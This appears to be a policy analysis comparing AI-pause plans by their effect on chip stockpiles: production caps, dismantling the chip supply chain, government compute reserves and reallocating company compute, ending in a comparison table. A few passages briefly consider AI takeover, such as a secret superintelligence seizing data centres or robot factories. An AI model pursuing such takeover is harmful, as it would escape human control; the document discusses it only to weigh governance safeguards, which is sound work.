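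Tracking existing chips does not limit how many new ones factories make. If output kept growing on trend, a ten-year halt would end with more than 9,000 times as much computing power as it began with. That trend could not last, since investors would surely give up long before then, but even a small fraction of that growth would make the end of the halt very dangerous. Rules on chip production therefore matter far more to a halt of decades than to one of two or three years. A separate draft treaty, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does address the factories. One commenter notes that it restricts chipmaking technology at the 28-nanometre generation and finer, which would cover all modern AI chips.

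MIRI expects governments to reach the full agreement in stages. That is sensible diplomacy, but the order of the stages would affect the stockpile. If production were frozen a year after training was limited, rather than at the same time, the stockpile at the end of three years would be nearly twice as large.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion would have governments destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories, and the EUV machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Governments would also disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The participant thinks it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models again, even if every country tried as hard as it could.

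China's experience suggests this guess is not absurd. Another commenter, citing Reuters, notes that China has been trying to build its own EUV machine since roughly 2019. A team that included former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wants working chips by 2028. Meeting that target would mean the effort took about nine years, with state money, experienced staff and parts from existing suppliers, which would be gone after a worldwide dismantling.

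Even if governments spared all existing chips, almost all would wear out within about five years, so if the agreement collapsed after that, there would be almost no stockpile left to use.

In a reply, the AI Futures Project said that dismantling was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be trivial next to the billions under Plan A, but it might be the largest cluster left in a world that had scrapped its chips. In the group's hypothetical example, a secret project has worked on algorithms for ten years and by 2040 is only a few years from automating AI research, while the rest of the world is still arguing about how to restart.

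The commenter answered that hidden chips wear out too, and that a covert project could not buy replacements. Spies would probably find the project, and governments that had blown up their own factories would be ready to bomb it. Even a secret superintelligence would have less to work with, because there would be no large data centres or robot factories to take over. This is a good reply to the worry about a sudden takeover, but it is weaker against a patient government that had set aside several years' worth of spare chips before the agreement began.

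### A government reserve of chips

Governments could also leave production alone, buy chips during a slowdown, and release them gradually afterwards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes such a compute reserve.

A government reserve would keep some chips away from developers without shrinking the total stock. Suppose chip output stayed on trend for three years and governments bought all the chips above what a production freeze would allow. Developers would end up with 3.7 times today's stock, the same as under a production cap, and the reserve would hold another 11.9 times today's stock, or about 380 million H100e. At the prices that Google and Nvidia's customers now pay, about $4,000 to $17,000 per H100e, the reserve would cost $1.5 trillion to $6.5 trillion before buildings and power. Prices would fall over three years, but probably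 not enough to make the reserve a routine government expense.

Releasing the reserve slowly would not be enough to prevent a jump in developers' holdings. Factories would have grown during the pause, and in the year after it they would deliver about 23 times today's stock. If the government stopped buying when training resumed, developers' holdings would grow sevenfold in a year, even if no chips left the reserve. To prevent this, the government would have to keep buying chips for years, in growing quantities. A production cap avoids this problem by keeping the factories small.

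Government purchases would also replace demand that a pause might otherwise remove, so the reserve could enlarge the stockpile it was meant to manage. But a government could start a reserve without an international agreement, and could change how fast it released the chips as it learned more about the risks.

### Moving chips from research to customers

Larsen and Dean's proposal of November 2026 does not require a limit on chips or a transfer of ownership. Companies would use less of their computing power to improve their models and more to serve customers. In an example on their website, a company puts 66% of its computing power into capabilities and 19% into serving customers. Under the proposal, those shares become 20% and 51%, and most of the rest goes to safety research and to systems that check for misuse.

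Their estimate that a stricter 15% limit would cause a year's delay is plausible. Lowering the share of compute used for capabilities from 66% to 15% cuts that compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, growth makes up for the cut in 13 months. If it grows at the world's slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, that takes 19 months. After three years at the slower rate, the company would be using 3.5 times as much compute on capabilities as before the limit, while still obeying it. A fixed percentage delays growth once and then lets it continue at the old pace, so governments would have to keep lowering the percentage to get a longer delay.

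The compute could return to research quickly, because the company would already have running chips and staff who knew how to train models on them. Contracts with customers and cloud companies would slow the change, but the company could probably free a large share within days or weeks if it was willing to turn customers away. On the day the limit ended, it could put 4.4 times as much compute into capabilities as the day before. After three years of trend growth, that would be 15.6 times as much as when the limit began.

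Auditors might not notice a secret switch at once. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies log every job and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In two weeks, Colossus 2 could complete a training run about twice the size of Grok 4's. Larsen and Dean also think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the limit, could really be using 21%, or 1.4 times the limit.

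An earlier, stricter proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the American government could pause progress by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Its longer-term rule would require perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. If a company using that 5% for capabilities went back to 66%, its capabilities compute would increase 13-fold overnight. Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose such rules on American companies with almost no preparation, whereas any production cap would need more.

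A pause of this kind would give companies much more to sell, and if customers wanted it, the revenue could pay for more chips. Larsen and Dean think the year's delay would most likely be insufficient to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put Plan A or Plan S in place. If governments failed to do so, companies would end the year with more chips and no rule about how to use them.

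### The plans side by side

The multiples in the table assume that no chips retire. Those for Plan A use the scenario's own growth rate. Those for the other plans use today's 2.5-fold trend wherever the plan does not limit output.

| Plan | Output allowed | Stock multiple after three years | Who controls the chips | What happens if the plan collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Rapid growth, with monitoring | 126 | The US and China jointly, each able to destroy the other's data centres | Falls to about 1 if the destruction works; otherwise all the chips are available |
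| Plan A* | Heavily restricted; amount unspecified | Unspecified; 1.6 at 22% of today's output, 3.7 with a freeze | Unspecified | Unspecified; factories would need time to expand |
| Plan S, factories still running | Depends on the version | Up to 15.6 | Present owners, with monitoring | The whole stock is available for training |
| Plan S, supply chain dismantled | None | 1 or less | Unspecified for the remaining chips | Perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild |
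| Compute reserve | No limit | 15.6, of which developers hold 3.7 if governments buy the rest | Governments hold the reserve | Depends on who takes over the reserve; the enlarged factories keep delivering |
| Compute reallocation | No limit | 15.6 | AI and cloud companies, with outside audits | Companies switch chips back to research within days or weeks |
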